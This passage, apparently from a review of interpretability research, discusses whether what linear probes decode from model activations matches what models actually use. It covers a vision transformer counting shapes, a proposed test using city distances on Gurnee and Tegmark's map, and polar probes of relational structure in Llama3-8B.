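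Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still always answered "True" or "False" and that the removal was fairly small, about 6% of the activation's length for the shared features. These checks make it less likely that the flips came from general damage. But part of the contrast comes from how the features were selected, because the shared features had already been listed as ones the answer is sensitive to. When they ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The features that a probe weights most are thus a poor guide to what the model uses, though better than chance.

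Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what an image model uses. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. The model divides an image into patches, each with its own activation, and uses one more activation, called the CLS token, to produce the answer. Huang and Chang copied activations between pairs of images with different numbers of shapes and trained linear probes to read the count.

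| Activation | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does swapping change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch containing a shape | middle | poorly | yes |
| Patch containing a shape | final | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS token | middle | about 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS token | final | over 90% accuracy | yes |

In the network's middle layers, researchers replaced a shape's activation in a one-shape image with the same shape's activation from a two-shape image. The network then output "two", although both images had a shape at that spot. The activation must have contained information about the rest of the image that the probe could barely decode. In examples with three or four shapes, swaps moved the answer towards the other image's count, but often not all the way.

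Huang and Chang's tentative explanation is that patches affect the answer while attention is still moving information out of them, and that by the final layers the count has already reached the CLS token. Similarly, later tokens may copy a place's latitude from the activation at the end of "Lyon" in the middle layers. Editing the activation at "Lyon" after that would change nothing, even if the answer depended on the latitude. An intervention that fails at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a coordinate. Likewise, a low probe score doesn't guarantee that a model lacks information it can use.

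### Davis's test

In 2023, in the email that Marcus published, Ernie Davis suggested asking the model for the distance between a city that Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts in the Atlantic and a city that the map places correctly. This test does not require editing activations. If the model uses the decoded positions, its answers should contain the same errors as the map. Davis was willing to bet "very long odds" that they would not, and said that anyone who did not accept that result as evidence that the model doesn't use the positions would have to explain why.

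None of the studies described here has run this test on cities. To run it, a researcher could compare two errors. Let $y_i$ be a city's true position, $\hat y_i$ the position that the probe gives it, $y_j$ the position of a correctly placed city, and $D_{ij}$ the distance that the model states between the two cities. The errors are

$$\text{map error} = d(\hat y_i, y_j) - d(y_i, y_j), \qquad \text{answer error} = D_{ij} - d(y_i, y_j),$$

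where $d$ is distance on the globe. If a probe puts an American city too far east, the stated distance to London should be too short and the stated distance to Los Angeles too long.

The direction of the errors matters more than their size. A model probably knows little about obscure cities, so their decoded positions and stated distances will both tend to be wrong, even if the model never uses one to work out the other. Lack of knowledge alone would be a weaker explanation for errors that match in direction, though regional associations could still bias both the same way.

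There are reasons unrelated to the model's map to expect a negative result. Part of the map error may come from the probe's regression, and that part would not appear in the model's answers. The model may also have memorized common distances, such as the one from New York to London. A fair test would use pairs of towns that texts rarely mention together, and would first estimate how much of each town's misplacement comes from the probe.

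The closest relative of this test uses invented scenes. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave models short descriptions of objects on a grid, family trees, metro maps, social interactions and ordered variables. Their probe applies a learned matrix $B$ to the difference between the activations of two items:

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j).$$

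The length of $\delta_{ij}$ indicates how closely the items are related in the description, and its direction indicates the type of relation, such as "left of" or "above". Because the descriptions were new, the model could not have memorized the answers.

For 500 descriptions, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked Llama3-8B about one relation and compared its score for the correct answer with the probe's errors. The model tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe made larger errors about the type of relation. The probe's errors about whether items were related showed no such pattern, even though it decoded this property better. As in Elazar and colleagues' experiments, the property easier to decode was not the one more closely tied to the model's answers.

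They also steered the activation of the correct answer's token along the directions for relation types. In the middle layers, adding a direction raised the probability of the correct answer, and subtracting it lowered the probability. The two edits were the same size, so general damage to the activation can't explain why adding the direction helped.

This makes it plausible that the model uses what the probe decodes about relation types. But the comparison of errors only shows that the probe's errors and the model's wrong answers tend to occur together, and a confusing description could cause both. Davis's test is stricter because it requires the wrong answer to be the one that the wrong position implies. A researcher could also create the error deliberately by shifting a town's decoded position east by a known amount, and then check whether the model's stated distances to towns on either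 side change by the amounts that the new position implies.
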